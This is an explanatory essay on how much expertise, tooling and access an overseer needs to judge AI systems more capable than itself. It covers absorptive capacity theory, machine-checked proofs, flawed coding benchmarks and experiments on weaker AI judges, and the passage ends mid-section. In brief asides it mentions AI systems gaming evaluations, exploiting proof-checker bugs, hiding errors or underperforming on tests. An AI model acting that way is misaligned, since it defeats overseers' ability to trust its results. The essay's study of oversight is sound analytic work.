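# How much in-house capability an overseer needs to evaluate more capable AI

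## Why judging outside knowledge takes knowledge of one's own

Overseeing artificial intelligence means judging an AI system's output or safety and acting on that judgment. The overseer may be a person, an organization or another AI model, and now often oversees systems that can do things the overseer cannot. The difference in relevant ability between overseer and system is the capability gap, and the problems it causes depend on who the overseer is.

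A regulator can usually order a company to evaluate its system, but knowing what to ask for is harder. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which proposes building automated judges from the knowledge of independent professionals, notes that regulators rarely have the domain expertise to design evaluation criteria or to check that the judges work. Its authors have some reason to stress this shortage, since they are proposing a remedy for it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) likewise writes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to exercise them.

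An organization that deploys AI has a narrower job and usually less money for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, examines the case of a hospital that uses AI to help read head CT scans. Someone at the hospital has to bring together radiologists, IT staff, vendors and management. The framework lists limited resources, dependence on the vendor and poor IT infrastructure as constraints.

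The overseer can also be an AI model weaker than the one it supervises. For example, developers might use a small, trusted model to read the code a larger model writes and flag whatever looks wrong. Researchers call methods meant to make this kind of supervision reliable "scalable oversight."

All three overseers need some in-house capability, meaning their own expertise, tools and access, which they can use without asking the overseen party or a contractor. Expertise is only one requirement. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds authority, the practical means to act, and information complete enough to reveal problems, and warns that without these oversight can turn into formal compliance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity to oversee from the oversight an organization actually achieves, since a company with able staff may still skip the work because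 of cost or negligence. But the amount needed is least obvious for expertise, and research on firms bears on that question.

### Prior knowledge and absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, asked why some firms make good use of ideas from universities, suppliers and competitors while others miss the same ideas. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in a literature review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, treat recognizing, assimilating and applying as separate capabilities. Of the three, recognizing the value of outside information matters most for an overseer.

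The argument starts with individual psychology. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already have, so those with more concepts in an area learn more of what is new there. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students learning the programming language LISP did much better if they had already learned another language, Pascal, partly because they better understood various programming concepts. Besides facts, prior knowledge includes basic skills, a shared vocabulary, methods for solving problems, and awareness of recent developments in the field.

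If learning works like this, it is cumulative, so each piece of knowledge makes the next related piece easier to acquire, and a person's expertise changes only in small steps. Even very able people learn slowly in an unfamiliar domain. Brief exposure does little to help. Cohen and Levinthal point to Harlow's work on learning, in which practice on one type of problem produced little transfer to the next if it stopped before the learner had reliably mastered the first. A regulator that sends its lawyers on a short machine learning course should probably not expect them to be able to judge a safety evaluation afterwards.

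Breadth of knowledge matters as well as depth, because when it is unclear which field important new information will come from, a varied background makes it more likely that the information will relate to something familiar.

### Why one expert at the boundary is not enough

An organization's absorptive capacity depends on how well its employees share knowledge with each other, as well as on how much each can absorb. Many organizations rely on what Cohen and Levinthal, following earlier research, call a gatekeeper, who monitors outside developments and translates technical information into terms that colleagues understand. The colleagues still need enough background to follow the translation, and they need more of it the further their own knowledge is from the gatekeeper's. A single AI specialist in a ministry full of generalists may understand a developer's safety report well but fail to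 get an objection to it across to the official who signs the approval.

A lone gatekeeper works even less well when change is rapid and uncertain. If it is unclear who in the organization could use a new fact, the gatekeeper may not pass it to the right people, or may not see that it matters to anyone. Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of people to the outside environment in such conditions.

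Those people should not all know the same things. Shared knowledge helps a group communicate internally, but a group that shares a single specialized language can lose touch with outsiders and start resisting ideas merely because they came from outside, which is known as the "not invented here" syndrome. Katz and Allen found that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. But specialists with nothing in common cannot combine what they know. Cohen and Levinthal therefore favor partial overlap. They also count knowing who knows what, inside and outside the organization, as critical knowledge.

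A firm can try to buy this capacity by hiring, retaining consultants or acquiring another company, but Cohen and Levinthal consider these options "somewhat limited" where the capacity has to fit with the firm's other activities. Much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm itself (its routines, its needs, its outside contacts), and people acquire it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research by Lee and Allen that found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated. They also quote an executive's explanation of why AT&T kept Bell Labs inside the company: its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's own problems. Bought expertise still has value, but it is slow to become useful and depends on competent people already being there to receive it. Later studies of outsourcing take up this point.

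### Lockout

Because learning is cumulative, an organization's history limits what it can learn next. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in its absorptive capacity in a fast-moving field may never again be able to take in and use new information from that field, however valuable.

Cohen and Levinthal give two causes of lockout. First, a firm without expertise misses the early signs that a field has become important, so its expectations don't change and it sees no reason to invest. Second, re-entry becomes more expensive, because the knowledge the firm failed to build would have made the next stage of learning cheaper. Even a firm that eventually notices its mistake may find that catching up is no longer worth the cost. Lockout is hard to detect from inside because each step can be sensible given what the firm believes at the time. Cohen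 and Levinthal also observe that a firm needs some absorptive capacity already in order to judge its value properly.

Their example is the calculator industry, where the change from electromechanical to electronic devices drove out a number of firms. Cohen and Levinthal (1994), in *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*, argued that absorptive capacity also lets a firm predict technological advances more accurately. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, applied the same logic to countries. Where absorptive capacity is very low, they note, further growth in the world's knowledge may not increase the private incentive to catch up, because the people who would have to invest could use so little of it.

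If this holds for overseers, a regulator that lets its technical staff go during a quiet period loses part of its ability to notice that the period has ended, as well as a few years of work. However, the 1990 paper supports lockout only with argument and illustrations. Its data compare firms over a single short period, so they cannot show any firm becoming locked out.

### The model

The formal version comes from a paper that the two authors had published a year earlier. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates its central equation, which in standard notation reads:

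$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\left(\theta\sum_{j\neq i} M_j + T\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is what firm $i$ adds to its stock of knowledge in a given period, and $M_i$ is its own investment in research. The bracketed terms are the outside knowledge potentially available to the firm. $\sum M_j$ is the research of the other firms in the industry, $\theta$ is the fraction of it that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from beyond the industry, such as university science. The firm's absorptive capacity, $\gamma_i$, is the fraction of that outside knowledge it can use, from 0 to 1. If $\gamma_i=0$, the firm learns only from its own research, however much outside knowledge is available.

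The model is interesting because $\gamma_i$ depends on $M_i$. Research adds to a firm's knowledge directly and also raises the share of others' knowledge that the firm can use. Economists had generally treated leaks as a deterrent to research, since a firm has less reason to make discoveries it cannot keep to itself. In this model, leaks also give firms a reason to do research, because a firm that does none cannot use what leaks from its rivals.

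Absorptive capacity also depends on how difficult the outside knowledge is. Cohen and Levinthal expected knowledge to be harder to absorb when it is complex, builds heavily on earlier findings, is not written down explicitly, or was not produced with the firm's needs in mind. A fast-moving field requires a larger staff just to keep up. For an overseer, frontier AI has most of these features. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, firms facing harder knowledge do more research of their own because they need more preparation to absorb it.

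That prediction holds only up to a point. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, rebuilt the model under more general assumptions and objected that in Cohen and Levinthal's version the learning payoff of own research rises with difficulty without end. Own research adds nothing to absorption when absorption is either effortless or impossible, so the payoff must rise and then fall. It does so in a formula that Dreyfus uses for absorptive capacity, $\gamma = 1-e^{-M/\delta}$, where $M$ is the firm's own research and $\delta$ is difficulty. In an invented example, a firm does 3 units of research. At difficulty 1 it can use 95% of the knowledge outside, and a fourth unit of research would add about 3 percentage points. At difficulty 3 it can use 63%, and the fourth unit would add about 10 points. At difficulty 30 it can use less than 10%, and the fourth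 unit would again add about 3 points.

For oversight, this means that a widening capability gap could at first make in-house expertise more valuable and later make it nearly useless. An overseer cannot tell from the theory which side of the peak it is on.

Leahy and Neary also criticize the original equation for making $\gamma$ independent of how much outside knowledge there is. Under that equation, ten times as much outside research yields ten times as much usable knowledge, with no extra effort by the recipient. That is implausible for a regulator with a fixed staff and a growing number of safety reports to read.

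Overseers may need knowledge of their own even when they can draw on each other's expertise. *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production* (Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues, 2026) models people who divide their effort between producing knowledge and learning from others. If learning from others requires no preparation, people free-ride until the group does no better on average than if everyone had worked alone. If it requires knowledge of one's own, people no longer benefit from pure free-riding, and the group as a whole does better. In one special case, where someone with no knowledge of their own can learn nothing from others, each person spends more than half their effort producing knowledge, however many others there are to learn from.

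### What the survey data showed

Absorptive capacity can't be observed directly, so Cohen and Levinthal looked for evidence of it in research spending. If firms need their own research to learn, they should spend more on it where the relevant outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. The sample covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms in 151 lines of business. Cohen and Levinthal measured research spending as a percentage of sales, using Federal Trade Commission records for 1975 through 1977. In a separate survey, research laboratory managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven scientific fields was to technical progress in their line of business.

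The study had no direct measure of how hard the knowledge was to learn. Its analysis rests on the assumption that knowledge from basic sciences (biology, chemistry, mathematics, physics) is harder to learn because it is less closely aimed at a firm's needs than knowledge from applied sciences such as metallurgy or materials science. The results matched the prediction. In the analysis that adjusts for uneven error sizes, covering 1,302 units, the coefficient was 0.189 for basic science and −0.080 for applied science. A one-point rise in the rated relevance of a basic field went with research spending higher by about 0.19% of sales, while the same rise for an applied field went with slightly lower spending. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level under all three estimation methods.

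Computer science was an exception. The authors class it as an applied field, yet its coefficient resembled those of some basic sciences. They suggest that it had advanced so rapidly that it was hard to keep up with. This fits their theory, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

Sources outside the industry also fit the pattern. The coefficient was largest for knowledge from universities, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, which is the order from least to most closely aimed at a firm's needs. Only some of the differences between adjacent sources were statistically significant, and not under every method. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending rose where more knowledge leaked between competitors, though in one of the estimates the effect narrowly missed significance.

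These results show firms behaving as though they needed their own research in order to learn, but they concern spending and are not direct evidence of how well firms judge. Industries close to basic science might also spend more simply because the science offers more to discover, and the split between basic and applied science cannot fully rule out that explanation. Later work comes closer to measuring outcomes. Leahy and Neary list supporting studies of industries in thirteen OECD countries, of individual firms and of pharmaceutical research. They are most persuaded by a study by Wakelin, which found that innovating firms' exports responded more strongly to other firms' research than non-innovators' exports did.

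*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 works that cited the concept of absorptive capacity within about twenty years, but reports that the routines that produce the capacity remained, with very few exceptions, a "black box". *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity* (2006) argues that researchers had come to treat an abstraction as a thing, and that this stifled research. There is therefore decent evidence that having knowledge of one's own matters, but much less evidence about which people supply it and through what work.

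### Where the analogy with oversight holds and where it strains

Recognition is the part of the theory that carries over best. Someone who cannot tell a significant result from a trivial one has the same problem whether they are building a product or licensing one. The arguments about gatekeepers and lockout also apply, with little change, to regulators and deploying organizations, whose staff learn and forget much as a firm's employees do. Tran has extended absorptive capacity to public institutions, asking among other things whether a ministry can evaluate an AI system's performance independently of its supplier. That work connects concepts from 72 references and describes national indicators, but Tran acknowledges that the indicators mostly do not measure the actual correction of mistakes.

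The theory applies less closely to a weaker model supervising a stronger one. It draws on the psychology of human memory, and a model does not necessarily gain expertise on the job once its training is finished. A narrower claim might still hold, that a judge's ability to recognize a good answer depends on what the judge already knows. Experiments on AI judges can test this claim directly, which no one has done for firms.

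The analogy is weakest on what the knowledge is for. A firm wants to use outside knowledge, and its typical mistake is to miss something valuable. An overseer has to reject bad claims, and its worst mistake is usually to accept a false one. The equation can't represent that mistake because every term in it is zero or positive, so absorbing more never leaves the firm worse off. An overseer that absorbs a misleading safety case, however, may well be worse off than one that never read it. *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"* (1997) made a similar early criticism about commercial threats, objecting that Cohen and Levinthal's 1994 model left out a firm's ability to defend itself against an outside technology.

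In Cohen and Levinthal's model, knowledge leaks out at a rate that the firm takes as given. But an AI developer can choose which test results, logs and documents the overseer sees, and a sufficiently capable AI system might shape its own behavior under evaluation. An overseer may understand everything the developer hands over and still be wrong about the system, because the developer withheld something important. Cohen and Levinthal mention a similar problem in a footnote about markets for information, which often fail because the buyer cannot value what is on offer and the seller takes advantage of this. Overseers are often in that buyer's position, so in-house capability has to include tools and access as well as expertise.

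Firms also get feedback that overseers often lack. A company that misjudges a technology tends to see the effect on its sales eventually. A regulator that approves an unsafe system may not discover its mistake until the system causes harm, and if no harm occurs, the regulator may wrongly conclude that its evaluation was sound.

So the theory gives a reason to expect that overseers need knowledge of their own, but no estimate of how much. Making that estimate requires answering three questions. What expertise makes evaluation possible, given that some work is far easier to check than to produce? How does the need for that expertise grow as the capability gap widens? And does the expertise decay when the overseer delegates the work to a contractor or an AI?

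## Sorting what can be checked without the skill to produce it

An overseer needs more expertise to judge some work than other work. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, but finding the prime factors of a very large number may take years of computing. This is an example of verification asymmetry, which means that some work is much easier to check than to produce. If all AI work were like factoring, a widening capability gap would hardly matter for oversight. Since not all of it is, it makes sense for an overseer to start by identifying which claims are easy to check, and to save its scarce expertise for the rest.

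Some checks give the same result whether or not the person running them could have done the work. Someone still has to confirm that such a check tests the right thing, which usually takes knowledge of the subject.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest checks of this kind. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a formal proof, software checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular such software among mathematicians, proofs are written as code. A small component called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, and reading the result takes no mathematical insight.

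People can check a formal proof without understanding it at all. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had written with the company's model Claude. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Every independent checking program run on it has accepted it, although nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told NPR that he was more confident in this proof than in any other he had encountered.

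The checkers can confirm that the code proves a particular formal statement, but not that this statement is the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example. Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and every $n\geq 3$. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample and the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would quickly find the error. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous for an overseer, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

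This can happen without any dishonesty. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code, but 290 of the results did, and Xena counts around 38 of those whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code did more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

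Buzzard thinks a mathematician who knows Lean can typically compare the two statements easily. The comparison becomes hard when Lean's shared library, Mathlib, lacks the definitions that the statement needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, currently rests on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked carefully that those are correct.

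Anthropic's work on the invariant subspace problem, released on December 2, 2026, shows what a competent check of the statement involves. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the auditors rebuilt the proof on their own machine and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. They also read the formal statement to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a proof about those would have settled nothing new. Finally, the auditors deleted the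 requirement that the subspace be closed. The theorem is false without that requirement, and they confirmed that the proof then failed.

All of this could be done without the skill to find the operator, but it required knowing that the difference between a Hilbert space and a Banach space was essential and that the word "closed" could not be dropped. An overseer without that knowledge would have seen the same three verdicts and not known what to ask next.

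One way to reduce this work is to agree on the statement before the proof exists. Mathlib already contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown regards this as the best reason to trust the proof, since the usual way to fool a checker is to swap in a slightly different statement from the intended one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when Claude formalized that theorem earlier in the year, a program confirmed that Claude's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. The people who wrote those definitions had supplied the expertise in advance. Before seeing a developer's evidence, a regulator could similarly write down what the developer must demonstrate.

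The overseer also needs suitable equipment. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Fermat proof, and his computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until he could see it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard had the expertise but relied on Anthropic, whose work he was checking, for the equipment.

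The checking software can itself have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, partly because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless asked to. The usual protection is to run several independent checkers, since they are thought unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner has also written a formally verified checker.

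The number of claims that are easy to check is also growing. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 person-years, according to Hales, whereas Anthropic's system produced the much longer Fermat formalization in 11 days. When a proof has no formal version, experts still have to read it. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier paper Alpöge wrote with Claude, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, ran to nearly 100 pages that the Stanford topologist Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written". An overseer who can require a machine-checked proof may save its experts months of such reading, but few claims outside mathematics are precise enough to have one.

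### Test suites and comparison with an original

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so developers test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Tests are quick to run and easy to read, but they can reject good work and accept bad work.

SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, had the first of these faults. It consists of real problems from open-source projects and grades a model's code by running tests automatically. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, a subset that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark even if every problem outside the audit was sound. These flaws remained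 even though OpenAI had created this version to remove impossible tasks from an earlier one. Anyone who looked only at the scores, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, could have attributed some failures caused by faulty tests to the limits of the models.

Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench benchmark to review 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed code changes. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed the automatic tests. For each rejection, they said whether the change failed to do its job, broke other code or was poorly written.

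The AI coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code had become the minimum and that the useful question was whether a maintainer would merge it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the AI agent never sees the tests, and its work is also graded against criteria written by maintainers, which cover correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's own conventions. FrontierCode is a better check than a test suite alone because it contains more of the maintainers' expertise, but writing the criteria required people who already had that expertise.

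An overseer also has to check the tests more than once. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then examined that benchmark too.

When an AI system rewrites something that already exists, the overseer can compare the new version with the original. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the example of zlib, a widely used compression program. An AI converted it from the programming language C to Lean, and the new version passed the test suite. The AI also proved that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the same data, at every compression level. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but a program that left the data unchanged at both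 steps would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover how much smaller the files become or whether other programs can read them. To notice these omissions, an overseer needs to know what people use compression for, but not how to write a compression program.

### When the judge cannot answer the question

An overseer can't verify many claims by checking a proof or comparing them with an original. If an AI system answers an accounting question or argues that a model is safe to release, somebody has to judge the content. The previous section suggested that a judge's ability to recognize a good answer depends on what the judge already knows, and experiments with AI judges have tested this.

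*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 answers from six language models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions came from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark, and the other 160 were new questions that experts in business and finance had spent about an hour each on. One question is about a company that leases telephones for two years from April 1, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. It asks how the lease affects the company's accounts for that calendar year. The correct answer is an expense of $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total spread evenly over two years. A judge who did not know this accounting rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company paid that year.

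Three analysts with finance or similar degrees graded every answer with the correct solution in front of them. They marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. After the researchers removed the 13% of cases without a clear verdict, five of the models acted as judges of the same answers. Each judge worked without a reference answer, with a reference answer that it had written itself, or with one from a human expert. (A reference answer is a trusted correct answer that a judge can use for comparison.)

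Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The researchers had also recorded whether each judge could answer each question itself. For three of the judges, grading one answer at a time, agreement was as follows:

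| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

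Without a reference, these judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions that the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. Yi 1.5 34B was the exception among the five, but it judged both kinds of question poorly. The effect was largest when judges had to pick the better of two answers. With its own references, GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on questions it couldn't. An overall score hides this gap, especially for a strong judge, because it can answer most of the questions.

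When the researchers gave the judges a correct answer and changed nothing else, most of the gap disappeared. So these judges could mostly compare two answers well enough, but they had not known which answer was right. Without this test, the pattern might only have meant that hard questions are hard for everyone to answer and to grade.

A weaker judge can therefore sometimes do better than a stronger one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, scored 0.63 overall with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it had written itself. This held only when the judges graded answers one at a time. When they chose between two answers, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56.

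A wrong reference answer is worse than none. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Even the original MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent for 15 of the 40 questions in the study. But when people confirmed that GPT-4o's own answers were correct, these worked about as well as human references, with no statistically significant difference. An overseer can therefore let an AI system draft its reference answers if it has someone who can tell which drafts are right.

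### Errors that are harder to catch

Krumdick and colleagues varied what the judge knew, but an overseer also needs to know what happens as the system being judged improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Variation in Verification*. They used each of 15 models both as a generator, which produces answers, and as a verifier, which judges whether an answer is correct. The verifiers had no reference answers. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning.

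Two rates describe how well a verifier does:

$$\text{TPR}=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct}),\qquad \text{TNR}=P(\text{reject}\mid\text{wrong})$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The TNR usually matters more for safety, because a verifier with a low TNR accepts many false claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates.

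Verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues explained the drop from the verifiers' written reasoning. A verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. When a question has few answer options, this habit can make a verifier worse than a coin toss. If there are three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones, it rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one whenever the generator made the same mistake.

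The strength of the generator mainly affected the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so the gap is not simply due to strong models failing on harder problems. Weak generators contradicted themselves or made arithmetic errors, which a verifier can detect from the text, while strong generators tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The pattern also appeared with two verifiers trained to reason at length before answering, and with a much larger model.

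It would be natural to respond by using a more capable verifier, and averaged over all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying. But the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem:

- On problems of medium difficulty the relationship was close to a straight line, so each gain in solving ability went with a similar gain in verification.
- On easy problems it was flat in the sense that solving ability no longer told good verifiers from bad ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. A model may know the right answer and still miss a subtle flaw in someone else's reasoning.
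- On hard problems extra ability hardly helped. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one set of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier must pass some threshold of ability before it becomes reliable, and that none of their models was above it.

The threshold on hard problems is a conjecture, because no verifier in the experiment was good enough to show what happens above it. The plots do show a threshold on fairly easy problems, where verification improved sharply once a model could solve more than about 90% of them. The overall pattern is similar to what Leahy and Neary predicted for firms, that a firm's own knowledge helps most when the outside knowledge is moderately difficult.

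When the generator was strong, the choice of verifier made little difference. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved the accuracy of the generator's output by similar amounts, at most about 10 percentage points. An overseer of a strong generator would gain little from a moderately better judge, and would probably do better with trusted reference answers or a part of the claim that it can check easily.

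All of these problems had definite answers, and the errors were unintentional. A system that hid its errors on purpose might leave even fewer signs. The models are also far weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the exact rates will not apply to current systems. The reason for the decline probably still applies, because any generator that stops making obvious mistakes leaves only the less obvious ones to find.

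### Better output and weaker checking

An overseer may not notice this decline, because the output can improve while the checking gets worse. If a generator is right with probability $g$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-g)(1-\text{TNR})}{g\,\text{TPR}+(1-g)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

In a hypothetical example, a generator is right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (the true positive rate) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (the true negative rate). Of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct, and the verifier accepts 540 of them. It also accepts 80 of the 400 wrong answers, so 80 of the 620 accepted answers, or 12.9%, are wrong.

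A new generator is right 90% of the time, but its errors are subtler, and the same verifier's true negative rate falls to 0.4. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 810 of the 900 correct ones and 60 of the 100 wrong ones, so 6.9% of the accepted answers are wrong. Users see about half as many errors as before, even though the share of errors that the verifier catches has fallen from 80% to 40%.

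The rejected answers change too. With the old generator, 320 of 380 were wrong. With the new one, 40 of 130 are wrong, so more than two thirds of the verifier's rejections are mistaken. Staff who check these rejections will find that most of the answers were right, and may reasonably start to take rejections less seriously, although the verifier still catches some real errors.

Verification lowers the share of wrong answers only if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, which means that its true positive and true negative rates must add up to more than 1. Zhou and colleagues measured a true negative rate of 0.17. If the true positive rate were 0.9, the sum would be 1.07, and verification would cut the better generator's share of wrong answers only from 10% to 9.3%.

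Whether the weaker checking matters depends on how much harm an error would do. For routine customer questions, an overseer may accept 6.9%. If a single accepted error could be disastrous, the overseer needs to know how many errors its verifier misses, and it can't learn that from the quality of the output.

### Sorting a claim

Most claims about an AI system's safety combine parts of different kinds, so it helps to separate them first. Suppose a developer says its model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and cites a low score on a test. An overseer with access to the model can confirm the score by rerunning the test, which takes little knowledge of biology. Deciding whether the test measures the relevant ability takes a biologist, much as confirming a formal statement takes a mathematician. There is no easy way to check whether the model did its best on the test, and there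 is no reference answer for whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

For each part, the overseer can ask whether an easy check exists and who will confirm that it tests what was intended. If there is no such check, the next best option is a trusted reference answer. Without one, the overseer has to rely on its own ability to answer the question, or on methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

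| What the overseer has to judge | Available check | What it leaves to judgment | Expertise and tools needed in-house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The factors of a large number | Multiply them | Almost nothing | Arithmetic |
| A theorem with a machine-checked proof | Run several independent proof checkers | Whether the formal statement is the intended theorem | Someone who knows the field and reads Lean; a large enough computer |
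| A code change with tests | Run the tests | Whether the tests are fair and complete, and whether the code is worth keeping | An engineer who knows the project |
| A rewrite of an existing program | Compare its behavior with the original's | Which properties the comparison leaves out | Someone who knows what users rely on |
| An answer to a question with a trusted reference answer | Compare the two | Whether the reference is correct | An expert to confirm the references; a weaker judge can often do the comparing |
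| An answer that the overseer could have produced | Solve the problem independently | Subtle errors in plausible reasoning | The skill to do the work, and an estimate of how many errors the overseer misses |
| An answer that the overseer could not have produced, with no reference | None that is reliable | Nearly everything | More than the overseer has; until it finds a narrower claim or outside help, it should treat the answer as unverified |

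## How the need for expertise grows with the capability gap

Whether an overseer knows enough depends on whose work it is judging. Zhou and colleagues found that the same verifier caught far fewer of a strong generator's errors than of a weak one's. Researchers studying firms had reached a similar view much earlier, and their work is in one way more relevant, since most overseers are also organizations.

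### Distance between firms

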